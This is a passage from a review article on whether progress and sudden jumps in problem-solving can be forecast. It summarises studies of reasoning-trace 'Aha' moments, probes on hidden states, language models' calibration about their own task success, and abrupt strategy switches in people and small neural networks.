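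Progress can instead be defined by accuracy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, studied small models built on GPT-2 (2019) and Llama-1B (2024) that carry out a fixed number of reasoning steps in their hidden states, without writing them down. Let G_t be the model's expected accuracy if it had to answer after step t. The remaining progress after t of K steps is

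Ω_t = max(G_1, …, G_K) − max(G_1, …, G_t).

Chen and colleagues trained a small estimator to predict, from the steps a model has already taken, how far its accuracy would still rise above its best so far. If the best accuracy so far is 20% and a later step would bring it to 70%, the remaining progress is 50 points. Remaining progress falls to zero once the model has reached its best accuracy, even if many steps remain. They used the estimates to decide how long the model should continue. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by up to 7.2 points, partly because the model avoided extra steps that had sometimes overturned a correct answer.

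This is closer to what a warmth rating is supposed to measure. But the estimator predicts how much improvement remains, not when it will come. With an estimate of 50 points, the jump could come at the next step or at the last one. Training the estimator also requires problems with known answers.

### Do "Aha" moments in the text mean anything?

Reasoning models sometimes interrupt themselves with phrases like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to these apparent "Aha moments" in 2025, when it described how it trained its R1 model. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such shifts in strategy lead to better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, all released in 2024, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. During training, they tested the smallest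 model on cryptic crossword clues, maths problems and sliding-block puzzles, and the two larger ones on maths. GPT-4o labelled whether each of the more than one million resulting traces contained a shift, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro define an Aha moment by three conditions, which apply to one problem at one checkpoint:

- At every earlier checkpoint, the model nearly always failed the problem.
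- At every earlier checkpoint, it rarely changed strategy while working on the problem.
- At the current checkpoint, traces with a change of strategy are correct more often than traces overall.

This definition combines two time scales, a single attempt and a whole training run. It also requires many finished attempts with graded answers, so it can identify an Aha moment only afterwards. The strict detector found such moments in only 1.79% of samples across all tasks and checkpoints.

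Strategy changes of any kind appeared in 6.31% of traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the others. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the paper's counts imply that about 83% of the traces with a change came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. On maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, accuracy was about 8 points lower in those with a change. In crosswords, traces with a change were correct more often, but this advantage was not reliable when comparing attempts at the same problem.

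A "wait" in a maths trace was a mild sign that the answer would be wrong. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024). The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often R1 changed strategy, but all are below 5%. The pattern doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

Reconsideration helped more when the researchers triggered it. After a first attempt, they ran the model again with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose by less than half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on the sliding-block puzzles.

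The 8.41-point gain is an average over all maths attempts. It was larger among the fifth of attempts with the highest uncertainty, measured by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Uncertainty could help an engineer decide which problems to retry. However, the main comparison didn't include a second attempt without the instruction, so some of the gain may have come from trying again. High uncertainty after a failed attempt also doesn't indicate that a solution is close.

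Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Understanding Aha Moments*. They compared four models trained on R1's reasoning output, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, with ordinary models of the same sizes. The puzzles were Knights and Knaves, where the solver works out who is lying, and Countdown, where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The R1-trained models wrote "Wait" and "Hmm" far more often. On harder puzzles, they also less often showed what the paper calls reasoning collapse, such as drifting between languages or repeating the same argument until they ran out of space.

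Reconsidering could plausibly help in this way, because a model stuck in a loop can't reach the answer. But the two groups of models differed in all of their reasoning training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Aha moments. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces from the same model, which better tests whether a particular shift predicts success. The two results are compatible if training that teaches a model to reconsider also makes it more robust, while any single "wait" is mostly a sign of trouble.

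### Finding the answer and passing it over

Maths problems may be a poor test of insight, since many can be solved step by step. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, used 201 Japanese children's riddles, which depend on puns, alternative readings of numbers, or taking written characters apart. They gave 120 of the riddles to 126 people, who solved 52.9% on average. They also tested 38 language models, released between 2023 and 2025, without web access. On the same 120 riddles, reasoning models averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest and best model tested, scored within the margin of error of the human average. Larger models did not generally do better, but newer ones did, so the low averages are a poor guide to models released since.

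The more interesting result for forecasting is that models sometimes wrote down the correct answer, kept searching, and then gave a wrong one. Mizumoto and colleagues could check this in four models. Such cases made up 5% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% from Claude Opus 4, 31% from DeepSeek-R1 and 39% from Grok 4. They counted every wrong answer where the correct word appeared in the trace before the final answer. Some of these may be passing mentions that the model never considered as a solution, so the true rates could be lower.

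*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in eleven mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, whose developers do not publish their sizes. Guo and colleagues gave the models 400 rebuses in Chinese and English. In each trace, they tracked the model's candidate answers, the clues it used, and whether the clues fitted the candidates. This let them identify when the model reached a better interpretation and check whether it kept that interpretation.

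GPT-5.5 dropped 7.7% of the better interpretations it found, and Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 60.2%. In traces where a model identified a conflict between its current answer and a clue, it failed to improve the answer afterwards 33% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Revision still helped overall, because every model's final answers were right more often than its first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 points.

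Comparisons between these models are uncertain because the study could use only the reasoning that each developer shows, which averaged 154 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.5 and about 19,200 for Kimi K3. Even so, the riddles and rebuses show that any alarm based on a model's candidate answers could correctly detect the solution in the trace and still mispredict whether the model would give it as its answer.

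### Reading the answer before the model states it

A probe can sometimes recover a model's final answer from its hidden states before the answer appears in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows this in two larger models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers trained probes to predict the option the model would eventually choose. For comparison, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they had another model judge from the text alone whether the first model had settled on an answer.

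On fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes were already quite accurate at the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed the model's answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on. The earliest predictions therefore came on questions that left the model little to work out. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe applied even earlier, at the last token of the prompt, to predict the model's eventual yes-or-no answer. If the probe succeeds there, the model had begun to favour its answer before writing any reasoning, and that answer may well be wrong.

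The gradual rise on hard questions is an average over many traces, so it could hide jumps in individual ones. Boppana and colleagues show one such jump, in a trace where DeepSeek-R1 was about 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for an old version of Python. At step 38 it turned to the version named in the question, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

The researchers also tested whether phrases of reconsideration or sudden realisation coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these phrases about twice as often in traces where the probe had not been highly confident throughout. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift. In GPT-OSS, the phrases tended to come before the shift. The results also changed considerably when the researchers changed the time window or the size of shift they counted,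 so the phrases are not a dependable warning of a shift.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for a jump in confidence within individual reasoning traces. They tested gpt-oss-20b (2025), Qwen3-14B (2025) and Gemma 4 26B (2026) on maths, logic and science problems. After every sentence of a trace, they made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the point where the largest rise occurs the commitment boundary. After this point, the model's answer hardly changed, although the trace often still contained doubts and rechecks.

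The results of changing numbers in the text support this interpretation. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. However, the boundary marks where the model settles on an answer, which may be wrong. Scalena and colleagues also excluded traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence only a little, which favours traces with a clear jump.

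Finding the boundary this way requires a separate run for every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained probes to recognise from the hidden states whether the model had reached its final answer. These are the results on MATH-500 problems that the probes had not seen in training:

| Model | Alarm before the boundary | Alarm exactly at the boundary | No alarm | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
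|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 27% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16% | 15% | 25% | 30% |

Most alarms came at or after the boundary, so at best the probe detects the boundary as it happens. That is good enough for its intended purpose of stopping a model that has already settled on an answer. Scalena and colleagues count an earlier alarm as an error because stopping there could cut off useful reasoning. They didn't train a probe to predict an approaching boundary.

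Earlier attempts at the same problem might be a better guide than the hidden states to when the final answer will arrive. When gpt-oss-20b attempted a maths problem several times, its temporary wrong guesses were largely the same each time and came at similar points in the trace. Predicting from earlier attempts would resemble using other people's results in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiments. Scalena and colleagues did not test whether such predictions work.

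A probe that seems to read the answer early may also be detecting only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a hidden state must contain information about the next word, so if that word is the answer, a probe can recover it without detecting any decision. They tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. The probe identified the answer 18% of the time, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. This rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

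Han and colleagues then looked at the token just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 97% of the time, but one trained to predict the final answer was right only 22%. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, showed the same pattern. In these cases, a successful reading predicts a word only a few tokens ahead, which is no use as a warning.

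This doesn't explain every result. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on multiple-choice questions, and could read the final answer far more easily than the next candidate mentioned. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so they could not tell which was responsible. Tasks evidently matter, though. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that on maths and logic problems, a probe can confidently read the final answer at only a few points, which tend to come near the end of the reasoning.

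Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose probes could predict, before a model produced its answer, whether its chain of thought would end in a correct one, using the model's hidden states. This is a different task from predicting the answer itself, and such a forecast can be useful without identifying when the model will reach the solution.

A monitor can also try to detect that a model won't reach a solution. In *UPAIR*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined two signals: how much the model's hidden states were still changing, and how uncertain a smaller model remained about the answer after reading the same text. They classed the reasoning as stalled if the hidden states had nearly stopped changing while the uncertainty remained high. They tested this on three 2025 models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-weight model trained on R1's output), using maths,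 science and coding problems.

The monitor flagged 64.3% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer and 5.4% of those that ended in a correct one. This is a useful degree of separation, but the figures don't measure how far in advance the flags came. Of the flagged traces, 19.7% reached a correct answer without intervention. The monitor had classed these as stalled, like the failures, so its flags gave no indication that a solution was coming.

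## Language models predicting whether they will succeed

Researchers can also ask a language model for the probability that it will succeed at a task. This estimate is more like a person's feeling of knowing than a progress bar, and it is easier to score because the task ends in success or failure. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models tended to be better calibrated and better at evaluating their own answers. Later results on coding tasks and on *agents* (models that work in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line) have been more mixed.

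### Estimates before a coding task

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing which tasks they would solve.

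More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, and most Claude models discriminated less well than several of the other models.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for estimates on longer tasks at a computer's command line, such as configuring a server. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two small models of nine billion weights. Each model saw only the task description before it gave its estimate. Overconfidence is in percentage points:

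| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the estimates were still too high. On one of its tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

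GLM-5.2's lead is less impressive on the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It scored 0.21 on TBLite, and the small models scored 0.30 to 0.40. A forecaster who gave GLM-5.2's average success rate for all 100 tasks would score no worse than 0.728 × 0.272, or 0.20. The best of the three models was therefore slightly less accurate than this constant forecast, although the average is only available after testing.

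The leading models of early 2026 were overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in a software project. For each task, one agent wrote the solution and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before any work began, the second agent could read the project's files but not run them. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini, with wide margins of error.

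Seeing the finished solution did not improve the predictions of any of the three models. AUROC was slightly lower afterwards for all three, though none of the differences was significant. On one task, the agent first put the chance of success at 45% because the solution depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a plausible-looking solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

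### Learning caution from failure

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models improve their forecasts after seeing their own results. They offered each model 512 different sequences of nine coding contracts. A contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and learned the outcome, and all of this stayed in its input for the next contract.

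Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A perfect forecaster would accept half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better than before at telling which tasks it could solve.

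A model can profit from caution alone if its ranking of tasks is slightly better than chance. Suppose it would succeed on 60% of the tasks in the half it considers most promising, and 40% of the rest. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only the better half, it earns

0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = $0.10 per contract offered,

with exactly the same ranking. Most of the improvement in the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 was of this kind. Every model remained overconfident, giving itself an average chance above 50% after failing half the time.

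The experiment also gives some reason to take the stated probabilities seriously, because the models' decisions were roughly what a rational but risk-averse person would choose given those probabilities.

### Confidence during a task

The third experiment is the closest to a warmth study. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests. The ten include some models counted twice, at different reasoning settings. Models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, and after each one they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

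Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. They had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off) distinguished success from failure significantly better after submitting their answer than at the first step. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than those without it.

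The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they later failed, and in the later steps their AUROC fell below its starting level. The rise in confidence before failure is similar to the rise in warmth that Metcalfe found before wrong answers in 1986.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. They asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run:

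| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

The models' confidence fell towards their true success rates, and Claude's fell below it. But confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more before success (46 points) than before failure (38 points). Stopping runs when confidence dropped would therefore have ended many that would have succeeded.

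Several differences between the two studies could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model doing the task judged its own progress. The other study used harder tasks, and a second agent read the record of the work so far with instructions to look for signs of confusion. Whatever the reason, a rise or fall in confidence can't be interpreted the same way in every experiment.

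The clearest evidence on when confidence becomes informative comes from web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on 646 questions that mostly required long searches. Each model attempted every question eight times and stated its confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step distinguished right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was only 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at the 90% point. Combining confidence with four measures based on token probabilities did not help.

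Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. Confidence in a line of search does little to predict the outcome if the agent is about to abandon it. On BrowseComp, the hardest set of searches, 87% of attempts contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and attempts averaged 8.5 such phrases.

In one attempt, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches and was lowest just before the breakthrough. The fourth search combined all the clues and led to the right man's Wikipedia page, and confidence rose to 85% at the next step.

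After an agent's last change of direction, its confidence gradually became a better predictor of success, reaching a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 five steps later. This is hard to use during a run, because nobody can tell which change of direction is the last, or when the run is halfway through, until it is over. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than interrupting it.

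### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

These models had no special training in forecasting their success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, provided some, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The agent stated its confidence c at each step of a task. Once the attempt had succeeded (Y = 1) or failed (Y = 0), every step earned the reward

r = 1 − (c − Y)².

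This reward favours honest probabilities. If the true chance of success is p and the agent reports c, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of success would average a reward of 0.79 for reporting 30% and 0.43 for reporting 90%.

When Hathidara trained the agent on recorded attempts in three simulated environments, its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor given only the step number and the agent's output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, so some of the agent's apparent foresight could come from position in the attempt, as with the progress bars for reasoning models. After Hathidara statistically controlled for position and length, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

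Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to below 12. In the first three steps, AUROC improved by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward.

Because the agent attempted each live task several times, Hathidara could separate two skills that a single AUROC combines: recognising which tasks are hard for the agent, and recognising which attempts at a given task are going well. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although some early signal appeared in a second environment. The first skill is useful for deciding what to delegate, but only the second would give warning that a particular attempt is about to succeed.

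### Does a model know anything an outsider doesn't?

A model could forecast another model's success from how hard a task looks, without access to that other model, just as other students' results predicted success in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiments. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

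When both models could see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted whether they were correct better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, since it scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama scored 78.3%. The comparison therefore reflects knowledge of the exam material as much as self-knowledge, and it concerns answers already given.

The fairer test for forecasting shows the predictor only the question, not the answer. In that test, Qwen predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama did so with 77.6%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Llama had no useful private information. However, Llama gets about 78% of the exam right, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would be about as accurate as either model. The similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence about what information either model had.

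Their more practical finding is that past results help with prediction. They trained one small model on the records of eight models, and it judged answers more accurately, by 2.2 points on average, than eight separate predictors each trained on one model's records, so records from other models evidently help predict how a given model will do.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these can miss private information because models tend to get the same questions right. Their three models, each with seven to nine billion weights, had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. So using Gemma's result on a factual question to predict Qwen's would work about 80% of the time, without any information about Qwen.

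To get round this, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. For each target, one probe used the target's own hidden states and others used those of different models, all recorded after the model read the question and before it answered. They trained the probes on all kinds of questions, then compared them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

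On the full set of questions, the target's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. On the disputed questions, the result depended on the subject:

- On factual questions, probes on the target's own hidden states did about 5% better. The advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that the model is retrieving a fact it may or may not have stored.
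- On maths problems, they had no advantage at any depth.

This is reasonable evidence that a model's hidden states contain some private information about which facts it can recall, but the result is less useful for forecasting than the 5% suggests. Identifying the disputed questions requires knowing both models' results, and on those questions any outside probe that relies on the two models agreeing is bound to predict poorly. The result also concerns probes, so it does not show that a model could put this information into words. Most of the jumps that people want to forecast are in reasoning, where the advantage was absent.

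For spoken self-forecasts by recent models, the best evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. Their twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one of nine tests, models predicted how well they would do in different exam subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts tracked the measured scores perfectly:

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's scores |
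|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself, from a description | .06 |
| The model's forecast for itself, after seeing the exact questions | .43 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | .40 |
| Other models' forecasts for themselves, averaged | .62 |
| Other models' measured scores, averaged | .83 |

Asking a model to predict its own performance worked barely better than asking it about AI in general, and the other models' actual scores were by far the best predictor. But nearly the same subjects were hard for all the models, and only about 4% of the measurable variation between subjects was specific to one model, so there was little model-specific information that could have improved a model's predictions about itself. Across the four simpler tests on which Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the frontier models were not detectably better than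 the smaller ones at predicting their own performance.

The main evidence for privileged access is still Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024), in which training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting features of its own responses from 32.6% to 49.4%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to predictions of how changing a prompt would affect a model's answer. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

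A model's ordinary outputs can also predict its success better than its ratings of its own skill. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave GPT-4o and three smaller models tables of data, such as medical or financial records, and had them estimate a probability for each row. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable. The variation in their probabilities from row to row predicted performance better, since a model that gives nearly the same number every time is probably not distinguishing the cases.

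### Using the estimates

A model's imperfect self-report can still be useful, whether or not it draws on information only the model has. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a confidence score before and after solving each problem. Higher scores went with higher accuracy both times, but the models did not consistently spend more or less time reasoning about problems where they had reported low confidence.

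Cao and colleagues therefore built a program to act on the scores. They used 100 practice problems to learn which combinations of the two scores usually meant a wrong answer for a given model. On new problems, the program either accepted the model's answer or told the model what it had been unsure about and had it try again. If the model made several attempts, a separate step chose among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual reasoning rose from 48.3% to 56.9%.

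Part of this gain comes from having more attempts, 2.4 per question on average. But generating four attempts at every question and combining them reached only 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost. So the program used its extra attempts more effectively, although the feedback between attempts may explain some of the advantage.

The program did not use the confidence scores to choose among attempts at the same problem. Cao and colleagues found that the scores often varied little between attempts and didn't reliably identify the best answer. Hathidara found the same weakness in the trained agent. The scores helped to identify difficult problems, but not the successful attempt.

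### Forecasting a change in ability

All these estimates concern what a model can do with its current weights. Let p_k(x) be the probability that the model saved at checkpoint k solves problem x. A self-report estimates p_k(x), but forecasting a jump during training requires estimating p_{k+1}(x) − p_k(x), the gain by the next checkpoint.

A model can estimate its current chance of success perfectly and still give no warning that its ability is about to jump. Suppose its true chance of solving a certain kind of problem is 2% at three successive checkpoints and 90% at the fourth. If it is perfectly calibrated, its estimates are also 2%, 2%, 2% and 90%, and nothing in the first three indicates that a jump is coming.

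No published study appears to have asked a model to forecast its own next gain, either at successive checkpoints or just before further training. Such a study would need an outside predictor for comparison and some problems that the model never learns to solve, so that false alarms could be counted. The prompt would also have to include something about the coming training, because a checkpoint otherwise has no information about its length or data. Early checkpoints may be unable to answer the question at all.

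Even accounting for changes in a model that have already happened is difficult. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) tested whether methods for estimating a model's confidence still work as its knowledge changes during training, focusing on questions that reveal those changes. Training the estimators on several checkpoints helped, but left substantial room for improvement.

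Models can also fail to predict how a much smaller change will affect them. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple arithmetic problem that both solved correctly. When the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered incorrectly in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Each model predicted that its answer would stay the same when shown both versions. A single example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but these models could see the entire change, which a checkpoint awaiting further training could not.

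Another problem is that training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the training changed how they behaved, so each model was to some extent describing how it had behaved before the training.

*MAGELLAN* (2025) comes closer to estimating a change in ability. It gives a language-model agent a trained module that estimates the agent's *learning progress* on many goals, meaning how much its success rate on each is changing. The agent uses these estimates to choose what to practise next, and it eventually mastered every goal in a large simulated set. The estimates come from the module, so they are not self-reports in the usual sense. A measure based on recent change would also stay near zero for a goal the agent had always failed, until it began to succeed.

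Methods that predict training results from outside the model are more developed than models' predictions about themselves. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) used features of the training data and a short trial run to predict how well Qwen2.5-7B would perform after additional training. Across more than 1,300 runs, its predictions were better than those extrapolated from the early part of the run.

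Language models can also act as the outside predictor. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed eleven language models the first 20% of other models' training runs, along with the settings and code, and had them predict the rest. They scored each forecast by how much it improved on repeating the last observed value, with 1 being perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

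In one test by Zhao and colleagues, language models came close to forecasting a change that the curve did not yet show. The test used training runs in which a difference in the code took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the difference, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order, while picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right for only 46% of pairs. The models depended on that description, and they forecast the course of a run rather than the arrival of a particular ability.

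Zhao and colleagues also tried the approach on a different kind of curve, the progress of AI agents doing research. Forecasts based on all of a task's runs ranked the tasks fairly well by how much gain was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For a single run, the forecasts were no better than assuming no change from the last observed value.

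## People and small networks that switch strategy suddenly

Jumps also happen during practice, over hundreds of short trials. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compares people and very small neural networks on a task with a hidden shortcut. Each network had only four adjustable numbers, so researchers can see exactly what changed before its performance jumped.

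### A task with a hidden shortcut

On each trial, people saw a cloud of 200 moving dots, all orange or all purple, and pressed one of two keys. The correct key depended on which diagonal of the screen the dots were drifting along. A happy or sad face then showed whether the answer was right. On the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people did little better than chance.

Colour was random for the first 400 trials. Then, without any announcement, it began to match the correct key every time. Anyone who noticed could ignore the motion and answer almost perfectly. The researchers revealed the rule only after another 400 trials.

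The final sample was 99 adults recruited online. Another 96 had to stop early because they were not accurate enough on the easier trials, so the results apply to people who had learned the original strategy well.

Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch as sudden if the curve was steeper than any in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, and 39 of those 49 said in a questionnaire that they had used colour. Another 18 people reported using colour, but their accuracy had not risen steeply enough to count.

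### A network with gates

Each network received one number for motion and one for colour, positive for one key and negative for the other. It multiplied each number by a weight and by a second adjustable number, called a *gate*:

output = motion × motion weight × motion gate + colour × colour weight × colour gate + noise

The sign of the output determined the key. After every trial, ordinary gradient descent adjusted the weights and gates slightly to reduce the error, and the researchers added a little random noise to each adjustment. They also used *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps chosen numbers small, to push both gates towards zero, so an input that did not help would have almost no effect on the output.

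They trained 99 networks on the same sequence of phases, with a longer warm-up, and compared them with people on three features. *Delay* is how long the switch took after colour became useful, *suddenness* is how steeply accuracy rose, and *selectivity* means that only some individuals switched.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay | 130 trials | 175 trials |
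| Accuracy on the hardest trials, just before and just after the switch | 62%, 83% | 66%, 86% |

Delays varied widely in both groups. Abrupt switches also occurred in larger networks with a layer of 48 hidden units, but in only 18 of 99.

Some of this agreement comes from the setup, because Löwe and colleagues adjusted each network's motion input to match one person's accuracy before the switch and chose a learning rate that matched people's average learning speed. The number of networks that switched suddenly also depended heavily on the noise, ranging from none without noise to all of them with enough of it. The similarity between 46 and 49 is therefore weak evidence that the networks resemble people.

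More impressively, one simple learning rule produced all three features together. Networks with a gentler form of regularisation also improved abruptly, but they lacked the wide spread of delays and the split between those that switched and those that didn't. They did better on the task because they all found the shortcut sooner.

### Why gradual learning can look sudden

The gates matter because the network multiplies two numbers that are both learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out what happens in this situation. In the simplest case, two weights a and b multiply to give an effective weight w = ab, and training tries to bring w to a target s. The loss is

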